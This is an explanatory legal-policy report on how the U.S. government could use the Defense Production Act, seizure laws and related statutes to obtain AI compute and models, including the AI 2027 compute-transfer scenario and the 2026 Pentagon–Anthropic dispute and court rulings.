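The order tells agencies to look for types of construction that they can exempt from detailed environmental review. It also provides a way for large projects to join a federal program that publishes permit schedules and tracks delays. The Army Corps of Engineers was to consider a general permit for work that affects wetlands and streams. A general permit saves time because the developer does not need an individual decision. But the Corps' existing general permit for commercial developments covers the loss of no more than half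 an acre of protected waters, which a large campus can easily exceed.

The order also presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not by itself require a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. If courts uphold that presumption, a Title III award for part of a factory's cost might not delay construction.

The time saved depends heavily on the site. A developer that has to fill several acres of wetland might save many months, while one building on dry private land might save nothing because it never needed the federal permit. Lawsuits are more likely to challenge an agency's decision on a particular site than to challenge the executive order itself, which mostly gives instructions to agencies.

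### Clean Air Act exemptions

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act lets the President exempt a plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury, for up to two years at a time. The President must find that the technology needed to comply is not available and that an exemption is in the interests of national security. In April 2025, Trump used this power to give dozens of coal plants two more years, until July 2029, to meet stricter standards. Environmental groups sued that June.

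The Section 112 exemption may help keep an old coal plant open, but the main problem for a large new gas plant is getting a construction permit that covers more common pollutants, such as nitrogen oxides, and the exemption does not waive that permit. Another emergency power in the Act can suspend parts of a state's air quality plan, but only if the governor asks the President, and for no more than four months. That might keep turbines running through a fuel shortage, but it is too short to justify building a power plant.

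In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency advised Maricopa County, Arizona, that TSMC could start building its chip factory before receiving an air permit, as long as it built only parts that do not emit pollution. Data center developers could use the same reasoning to put up a building while they wait for permission to install its generators. If the permit takes a year and the building takes nine months, they could save most of those nine months, but they would risk having a finished building they could not use.

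### Building on federal land

The federal government can avoid some local opposition by offering its own land. Existing laws let the Energy Department and the military lease property to private companies. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land at five bases that October.

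County zoning generally cannot block the federal government's own use of its land, but it is less clear whether it can block a private tenant's use. In 1987, the Supreme Court allowed California to require a permit from a mining company working in a national forest, because the state wanted to regulate environmental damage, not decide how the land should be used. A data center on an Energy Department site might therefore avoid a rezoning vote but still need a state air permit.

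A lease also requires federal work that a private site would not. The agency has to select a tenant, negotiate terms and complete an environmental review, which opponents can challenge in court. Some of the four sites are contaminated from nuclear weapons work, which limits where a company can dig.

The Energy Department originally planned for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and for data centers to operate by the end of 2027. Building on federal land could save the most time where the main obstacle is county opposition and the site already has strong transmission lines. Where the local utility lacks spare power, the tenant would still have to wait for new generation or build its own.

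## Requisitioning data centers

A new data center takes years to build even on federal land, so a government that needs one sooner might want to take over an existing one. The DPA no longer allows this. Title II, which let the President requisition materials, property and facilities, lapsed on 30 June 1953, as Levin notes, and Congress has not restored it.

Even under Title II, requisition was a last resort. The President had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source could meet it, and that the government had exhausted every other way of getting the property on fair terms. The seizure laws that remain in force are older than Title II, and Congress wrote them for factories, telegraph lines and land.

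### Four ways to get another company's compute

| Action | Who runs the site | Possible legal basis | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government buys capacity with a rated order. | The owner | Title I of the DPA | Its usual price |
| The government takes temporary use. | The government or its contractor | One of the older seizure laws, if its conditions are met | A fair rent |
| The government takes ownership. | The government or its contractor | Condemnation, for land and buildings | Market value |
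| The government orders one company to sell compute to another. | The owner | Title I, though nobody has tested it for compute | Payment from the buyer |

If the Department of Defense needed 50,000 of the 500,000 chips on a campus, a rated order for cloud services could get them without making the department responsible for the other 450,000 or for the building's cooling.

Rated orders under the DPA compel companies to accept government contracts, but the companies still own their data centers. People who expect the DPA to put AI under government control often assume that these orders would change ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how to reduce the risks of a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It suggests that the government may be able to set up such a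 project by using the DPA to compel companies to accept contracts. This could make several developers work for the same customer, but they would remain separate companies.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a strike after months of failed talks over pay. President Harry Truman feared the strike would cut off steel for weapons. Hours before it was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

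The companies sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a President needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had neither. His position as commander in chief did not let him seize mills at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving Presidents the power to seize property in such disputes. After the ruling, the union went on strike for about seven weeks.

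Two statutes, Title II of the DPA and section 18 of the Selective Service Act, allowed seizures in 1952. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. It called the DPA's procedure for condemning property "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson argued that a President's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject.

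| What Congress has done | The President's power, according to Jackson | A data center seizure that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its maximum | The government meets every condition of a seizure statute. |
| Neither authorized nor ruled out the action | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | No statute deals with the kind of seizure that the President wants. |
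| Ruled out the action, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | The President ignores the limits in the existing statutes. |

Justice Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest. A peacetime seizure of a data center without a statute would probably belong there too, because Congress once gave Presidents a general requisition power and let it expire, while keeping narrower, conditional laws. Declaring a national emergency would not by itself authorize the seizure, because a declaration only activates powers that other statutes provide.

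The government would argue that Congress, by letting the authority lapse, was only silent on seizures and did not forbid them. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld the President's suspension of American claims against Iran, partly because related statutes and a long history of similar settlements suggested that Congress accepted the practice. But Presidents have no such history of seizing domestic businesses since 1952. Judges would probably give a President more room after an attack on the United States than during a technological race with China.

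### The seizure laws that remain

| Law | When it applies | What the government may take |
|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act | A company fails to fill an order for goods that Congress authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists. | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company |
| Section 4882 of title 10, formerly section 2538 | A company refuses a government order "in time of war or when war is imminent". | A plant that makes, or could readily switch to making, arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" |
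| Section 706 of the Communications Act | The President proclaims a state or threat of war. | A "facility or station for wire communication" |
| Federal condemnation law | Congress has authorized an agency to acquire real estate for a public use. | Land and buildings, or their temporary use |

Section 18 (*Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code) is the only one of the two factory laws that a President could use in peacetime. A data center is a "facility" in the ordinary sense, but the government must first order "articles or materials" from a company able to produce them, and may run the seized facility only to produce those goods. Computing time is a service. The current DPA names services separately from materials, but section 18 does not mention services at all. The government might argue that a trained AI model is an article because it is a file that someone can copy and deliver, but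 this would be a very broad reading of a law written in 1948.

Section 18 is also slow for large purchases. For an order above $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session, which can take much longer than 60 calendar days because long recesses do not count. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, $25 million rents only about 300 chips for a year. The statute lets either chamber block the order during the wait, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of one-chamber veto in 1983. It is unclear whether the waiting period remains valid without the veto.

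The title 10 law, *Industrial mobilization*, has no spending threshold or waiting period. It dates to an act of June 1916, ten months before the United States entered the First World War, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The law applies when war is imminent, so the President could use it before fighting starts. A military confrontation with China over Taiwan might well qualify.

But this law covers only a "plant" equipped to "manufacture", or one that officials think could readily convert to manufacturing. A data center manufactures nothing in the usual sense. A wartime court might read "necessary supplies" broadly enough to include computing, but it would also have to read "manufacture" broadly. Both laws suit a chip factory or a server assembly plant much better. If TSMC's Arizona subsidiary refused a valid military order for chips during a war, the government would have a strong case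 for taking the plant.

### Communications stations and condemned land

Section 706 of the Communications Act allows the President, after proclaiming a threat of war, to close a wire communication station, remove its equipment, or let a federal department use the station in return for compensation. No one needs to have refused an order first. The Act defines wire communication to include the "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to sending signals by wire or cable.

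The most literal reading of Section 706 would cover a data center, because its chips constantly send each other signals over cables, but it would also cover almost any office with a computer network. Federal regulators have distinguished between transmitting data and processing it since the 1970s, and an AI data center mostly processes data. The routers and fiber lines that connect the site to the outside world fit the section best. Section 706 might therefore be more useful for disconnecting a data center than for using its computing power.

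Condemnation, the ordinary process for taking land for roads and military bases, can be fast. Under a 1931 law, the government gets title as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price, and the owner can dispute the amount afterward. The government can also use condemnation to take a building for a limited time.

A data center's building is real estate, whether the data center is classed as a plant, a facility or a station. Transformers and cooling systems built into the site may count as part of the real estate, but the chips probably don't, because operators replace servers every few years and can wheel them out. A temporary law during the Second World War let agencies condemn equipment along with the land it stood on. Without a similar law today, the government might get the building and its wiring while the owner claimed the right to remove the chips.

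An agency also needs Congress's permission to acquire the property, which a general defense budget may not provide for a purchase this large.

### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. For a permanent taking, this is usually the property's market value. In two cases about wartime takings, the Supreme Court explained how to value temporary use.

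In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army took part of a Chicago warehouse where General Motors stored car parts, for a year with an option to renew. The company had several years left on its lease. The government wanted to pay the rate for a long lease on empty space, but the Court held that it owed what a short-term occupier would pay a tenant in General Motors' position. The cost of moving the stock out could count as evidence of that price, and the government also had to pay for fixtures it destroyed or damaged.

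*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) arose from the Army's takeover of an Omaha laundry from 1942 to 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the company could claim more than rent if the long interruption had reduced the value of its customer routes.

A small cloud company with one data center would resemble the laundry. If its customers signed long contracts elsewhere during the seizure, the company could ask to be compensated for the lost value of those customer relationships. A large cloud company that moved customers to its other sites would have a weaker claim.

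An AI developer might care most about the months it lost on its next model. That delay could determine whether it led the market, but courts generally refuse to compensate for speculative profits.

The customers of a requisitioned data center might get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer lost a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and so owed the customer nothing. A startup with a cheap long-term contract for chips could be in the same position.

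### An invented example: one gigawatt for a year

If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a data center that uses one gigawatt of electricity has 500,000 chips. A government that requisitioned it for a year would get 4.38 billion chip-hours (500,000 × 8,760).

The rent depends heavily on which price the court accepts. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips in November 2026, but that group includes a cheaper consumer card.

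| Price | Per chip-hour | Rent for the year |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes' estimate for a B200 | $9.52 | $41.7 billion |
| The same price with an invented 40 percent bulk discount | $5.71 | $25.0 billion |
| Sarı's median for the newest chips | $5.45 | $23.9 billion |

The government would argue for a large discount because a customer renting half a million chips would pay less per chip than one renting a few. The owner would cite the General Motors case and ask for the price of a one-year rental in a tight market, which may be well above the yearly cost of a ten-year contract. If the government paid for electricity itself, it could deduct that cost from the rent, but at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a year's power would cost only about $530 million.

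A court would also have to choose between advertised prices and transaction prices. For Nvidia's older H100 chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, almost 30 percent above the transaction index of $2.74. For a one-year taking, the index of one-year H100 contracts in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* would be a better guide, at least for that chip.

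The House's draft budget for 2027 includes $552.8 million for DPA purchases. That would cover just over eight days even at the lowest figure in the table, $23.9 billion a year.

Congress might not have to approve the rent in advance. An owner can sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims and, if it wins, normally collects from a permanent fund for court judgments. But in the steel case, the Supreme Court noted doubts about whether owners could recover in such suits for property that officials had taken unlawfully. A company that thinks the seizure is illegal therefore has good reason to seek an injunction at once rather than wait for payment.

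### The compute transfer in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, contains the best-known plan for using the DPA to take over data centers. In the scenario's August 2027, AI systems are doing most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, and the White House fears losing its lead to China. Officials draw up a plan to use the DPA to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain.

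The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 percent to 50 percent. American companies together have 70 percent in the scenario, so the government would take about three-fifths of what OpenBrain's American rivals own (30 of 50 percentage points).

Title II of the DPA, which let the government requisition property, has lapsed, so the Act no longer lets the government take data centers outright. The best substitute is the power in section 101(a) to "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The Act's definition of facilities includes buildings and services related to their use, so a data center fits this definition better than it fits the terms of any older seizure law. The Justice Department has already interpreted "allocate" to include ordering an oil company to restart a pipeline.

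Still, when Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, it put allocation in Title I and requisition in Title II. Title II would have had little purpose if allocation let the President hand over a company's buildings. An order that reserved some of a rival's computing time for defense work would be much easier to justify than one that evicted the rival from its own site.

OpenBrain could also try to place rated orders for compute with its rivals. But the rules let a supplier refuse a private buyer that provides the same service itself, so a rival could refuse if OpenBrain also rented out compute. An order would be more likely to succeed if the Department of Defense bought the capacity and let OpenBrain use it as a contractor on a military program. The rivals would keep their data centers and get paid, though they might have little compute left for their own models.

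If a rival refused a military order, Section 18 would let the government seize its facility, but the government would have to operate it "through any Government agency". An agency could perhaps hire OpenBrain to run the site, but could not simply give it to OpenBrain. The constitutional requirement of public use would probably be less of an obstacle, since the Supreme Court has allowed governments to transfer condemned land to private developers for a public purpose.

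OpenBrain would receive the equivalent of about 25 million H100s, based on the scenario's figures for the size of China's main computing site and its share of the world total. At $2.74 per H100 per hour, a year's use would cost around $600 billion. By comparison, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026.

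According to a note in the scenario, the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and the government might buy them off. A negotiated deal would avoid most of the problems with seizure law and is probably the more realistic version of the plan.

An unlawful seizure could still matter if it lasted long enough. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days. In the scenario's August 2027, AI makes American algorithmic research 25 times faster, so 55 days would yield almost four years of progress at the normal pace. A judge could stop the transfer within days, but if higher courts suspended that order during an appeal, OpenBrain might get most of what it wanted before the final ruling.

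### Running a seized data center

In 1952 the steel companies' managers kept the mills running, and a government that seized a data center would need similar help. Section 101(a) of the DPA excludes "contracts of employment", so the President cannot use a rated order to make engineers work for the government. Under section 18, state and federal employment laws also continue to protect workers at a seized facility. The few technicians in the building might stay for their usual pay, but many of the people who keep a large cluster running work in offices elsewhere and could easily find other jobs.

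Software is another obstacle. The owner's software assigns work to chips, detects failures and controls access, often across several sites. Seizing one building does not give the government the administrators' passwords or the right to use all of the owner's code. Without the owner's cooperation, the government might have to install its own software on hundreds of thousands of machines, which could take up much of a one-year seizure.

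If the government combined several companies' data centers, it would also get different types of chips. Code written for Nvidia's chips has to be modified to run on Google's. *AI 2027* describes this problem in its fictional Chinese project, where mixed chips make training slower and more likely to fail. In the story, AI largely solves the problem within a month or two, but real officials could not count on that.

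Commercial data centers also have customers who need them. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), federal agencies and other public bodies use AI as the main basis for important decisions in more than 440 documented cases, and 60 percent of critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI. Seizing a busy site could disrupt a hospital or another part of the government. Demand for compute exceeds supply, so those customers could not all move elsewhere. A campus that one developer uses only to train models would be easier to take.

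No federal department is ready to manage such a disruption. The American Security Project points out that data centers are not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each of which has a lead agency. Officials would have to decide which customers to keep on a seized site, perhaps with little idea of who those customers were.

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The government mostly cannot requisition the clusters abroad, because the seizure laws give it no right to occupy a building in Norway or Japan. An American owner might agree to free up capacity at a foreign site, but the host country could object or take control itself, much as the Dutch government intervened at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Some foreign sites are also hard to protect. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck three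 Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

AI companies would prefer the government to buy compute before a crisis. In a letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called for a dedicated government supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators, comparing it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI would benefit, since the government would presumably run some of OpenAI's models on that compute. But the proposal would also avoid several problems of a seizure, because the government would have trained staff and working software before it needed them.

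The government would have to keep spending to keep such a reserve useful, because ten-year-old AI chips, unlike oil stored for as long, would be nearly worthless for training a leading model. The letter cites a report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. At the highest price in the hypothetical example, that sum would rent the one-gigawatt site for about eleven weeks.

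## Compelling AI developers to supply models, information or cooperation

A government with its own data center would still need a model to run there, and only a few companies make the best ones. In February 2026, the Department of Defense threatened to use the DPA to get a model on terms its developer had refused. The department never issued an order, so no court has decided whether the Act allows this. The Act's wording more clearly lets officials demand information from AI developers and gives competing companies an antitrust defense when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement.

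### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had supplied US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. By late February, Anthropic was the only one of its peers not supplying its technology to a new internal military network, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

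Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. According to the undisputed account of the meeting in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work. He said the department might instead use the DPA to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

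Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that current AI is too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. He also warned that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security.

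Hegseth answered on social media that the department needed "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, later made a more measured case for the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful uses.

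The Pentagon worried about who decides which lawful uses are allowed, because a supplier that can rule out one today might rule out another in the middle of a war. A promise to obey the law did not resolve Anthropic's concern, which was partly about the law itself.

The DPA threat also drew criticism from people who disagree about the Act itself. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus in support of a strong DPA", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Cato Institute called the Pentagon's threats executive overreach.

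### From compulsion to exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lawfare, a national security law publication, reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the DPA.

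Hegseth made the label official on 3 March, but it was narrower than he had announced. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, a senior Pentagon official told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

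The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. They produced opposite results.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. | "Any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. |
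| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. |
| Effect | Blocks this label, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

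In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's explanation implausible. Pentagon officials had first warned that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation, then dropped that claim when it became clear the company could not access a model already running on military systems. Lin also saw the earlier threat to invoke the DPA as evidence against the government, because it implied that Claude was essential rather than dangerous.

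The judges in Washington focused on future versions of Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions that the department considered necessary, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The opinion also said that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

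Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases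 since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, exclusion may put more pressure on a developer than the DPA does. The fines for disobeying a rated order are small, while Anthropic estimates its lost business from the label at billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But exclusion cannot get the government a model. If every leading developer refused the same use, the Pentagon would have to compel one of them, accept the refusal or build its own model.

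### Whether Title I covers an AI model

Title I of the DPA applies to "materials, services, and facilities". A developer that runs a model for customers on its own servers is providing a service in the ordinary sense, and the Act also defines services to include work needed to develop or use a "critical technology item". A copy of a model that runs on the government's own machines looks more like a material, which the Act defines to include products and related technical information. An argument that the Act does not cover models at all would therefore probably fail.

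The harder question is how far an order could change what the developer sells. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed this the day after Hegseth's ultimatum in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He distinguished a demand for different contract terms from a demand for a different model. A demand to remove the software that monitors a model's use would fall somewhere between the two.

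| What the government demands | What the developer has to change | The government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on the usual terms, ahead of other customers | The order in which it serves customers | Strong |
| Claude without the two usage restrictions | The contract | Contested |
| Claude without monitoring or filtering software | The software around the model | Uncertain, though Anthropic already sells agencies a version with less of it |
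| Claude retrained to drop its safety behavior | The model | Weak |

Priority would help an agency if a chip shortage made customers wait for access, but it would do little for an agency that already had its own copy of the model, because one customer's copy does not limit another's. Anthropic had not refused to serve the Pentagon or made it wait behind other customers, so an ordinary priority rating would not have settled the dispute.

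### Forcing a sale without the usage restrictions

Anthropic could try to refuse a rated order by arguing that the Pentagon would not accept its regular terms of sale, which had always included the two restrictions for military customers. The government could reply that Anthropic had negotiated other terms with other customers, so the restrictions were negotiable too. The Commerce Department could also override Anthropic's right to refuse.

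The government could instead use its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary or appropriate. It would argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same product under a different contract, while Anthropic would argue that it is a product the company doesn't sell to anyone.

The record in Anthropic's lawsuit helps the government on this point. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the restrictions are purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot directly see how the military uses Claude, so removing them would not require any change to the code. That does not fully answer the company's argument, because a supplier can take on a different risk without changing its product, as a car rental company would if it dropped a ban on off-road driving.

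Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed but thought the broad allocation wording slightly favored the government.

That advantage has probably grown since a federal judge accepted most of the Justice Department's broad reading of "allocate" in the Sable pipeline case. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, the government could cite that decision against an AI developer. The developer could answer that allocation means dividing something scarce, and that a model isn't scarce because anyone with the file can copy it almost for free.

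Hegseth had also told Amodei at the February meeting that the department had many other suppliers, which makes it harder to justify an order on the grounds that it needed Claude. His remark would matter much more under H.R. 7688, which would require a priority to be necessary rather than just appropriate.

### Forcing a developer to retrain its model

Federal agencies, including FEMA, have claimed that the DPA lets them make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, disputes this. Rozenshtein quotes his argument that if Congress intended to grant this power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The DPAS exception for items that a company does not supply also favors Baker's reading, although Commerce can override that exception.

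A retrained Claude would look much more like a new product than the existing Claude supplied under a new contract. The government's best reply is that the Act defines services to include the "development" of a critical technology item. On that reading, retraining is a service an AI developer routinely performs, even if it has never produced this particular model.

The closest precedent comes from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order because the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The DPA would give the government a better argument, since Congress wrote it to compel companies. But a judge might still hesitate to make a company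 build something the company considers dangerous.

An order to retrain would also be hard to enforce. A model's safety behavior develops through long training and is not a separate part that an engineer can simply remove. Researchers would have to prepare new data, retrain the model and test it, and the DPA could not stop them from resigning instead. If the new model performed badly, officials might struggle to tell deliberate obstruction from honest failure.

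The government could try to avoid this by ordering the developer to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Government engineers or another company could then retrain the model. The developer would probably be entitled to compensation, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. Valuing the weights of a leading model would be at least as hard as valuing a year's use of a data center.

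Even a successful transfer would give the government only one version of Claude. A deployed model does not change by itself, so Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Within a year or so, the Pentagon might want the next version and would need either a new order or a willing supplier.

### Major questions and free speech

Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized any executive branch power of great economic or political importance. Control over how a developer trains its most advanced model might well be such a power. Rozenshtein pointed out that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

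The government can answer that the DPA is explicitly about directing companies. Congress listed the powers to demand performance and allocate services, so officials would not be relying on an obscure clause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the doctrine does not belong in national security cases. These replies work well for an order that gives the military priority, but they are weaker for an order to retrain a model, because the Act does not spell out that power.

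The strength of a free speech objection also depends on what the government demands. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. If a developer's training decisions are similar editorial choices, forcing the developer to remove a model's objections to mass surveillance might make the developer express values it rejects. Several justices in that case doubted how far the principle goes, and the law on AI models remains unsettled.

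The government would argue that it was buying a tool for its own use, not forcing Anthropic to express a view. An analyst who gets an answer from Claude on a classified network is unlikely to take it as the company's opinion. The September ruling in Washington helps the government a little, because the judges treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as separate from its public advocacy. But they were deciding whether the Pentagon had retaliated against the company, not whether it could order the company to train a model differently.

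Because disobeying a DPA order carries criminal penalties, a company that received one would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. Many disputes would never reach court. Baker notes that a possible legal power can give officials "sufficient leverage" to get what they want through consultation. Anthropic did not give in, but a smaller company with one large government contract might have.

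### Reports on large training runs

Section 705 of the DPA lets the President demand reports and records, inspect property and take sworn testimony to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The government generally must keep the information it collects confidential, and a company that willfully refuses to comply faces the same maximum penalties as one that disobeys a rated order.

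Joe Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A company with 50,000 chips, each completing a quadrillion (10^15) useful operations a second, would reach the higher threshold in about 23 days.

A company above the threshold had to describe its training activities, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. The administration was starting to carry out the requirement in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). At that point, companies did not have to follow a common standard for their tests.

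Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before they were released. The reports could help officials judge this, but section 705 did not let them stop a release if they disliked the results. To do that, they would have needed another law or the company's consent.

Republicans called the requirement overreach. Their best legal argument was that section 705 is meant to help carry out a production law, and that regular reports on commercial products looked more like the beginning of a licensing system. The administration could reply that Congress had authorized studies of industrial capacity, and that officials cannot judge what AI could do for the military, or for its enemies, without knowing what the most advanced models can do. That is a reasonable argument for requiring the test results, but a less convincing one for permanent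 regulation.

Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers fewer dangerous models over time. The order allowed the Commerce Department to update the threshold.

In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not change section 705, which Commerce has long used for mandatory surveys of industries that supply the military. In January 2024, for example, it began asking American companies where they got their older types of chips. In 2021, the mere possibility of a mandatory survey helped it get data from chip companies.

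A future President could bring back the reporting rule without a new law on AI, provided that Congress has kept section 705 in force.

### An antitrust defense for AI developers

Competing companies that agree on production or share commercial plans risk antitrust lawsuits. Section 708 of the DPA gives them a defense if the government sponsors their cooperation. The President must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Officials can then bring companies together to draft a voluntary agreement, under rules about notice, attendance and record keeping.

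Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. The government must supervise the companies as they carry it out. Companies cannot claim the defense for an agreement they wrote on their own. An agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it.

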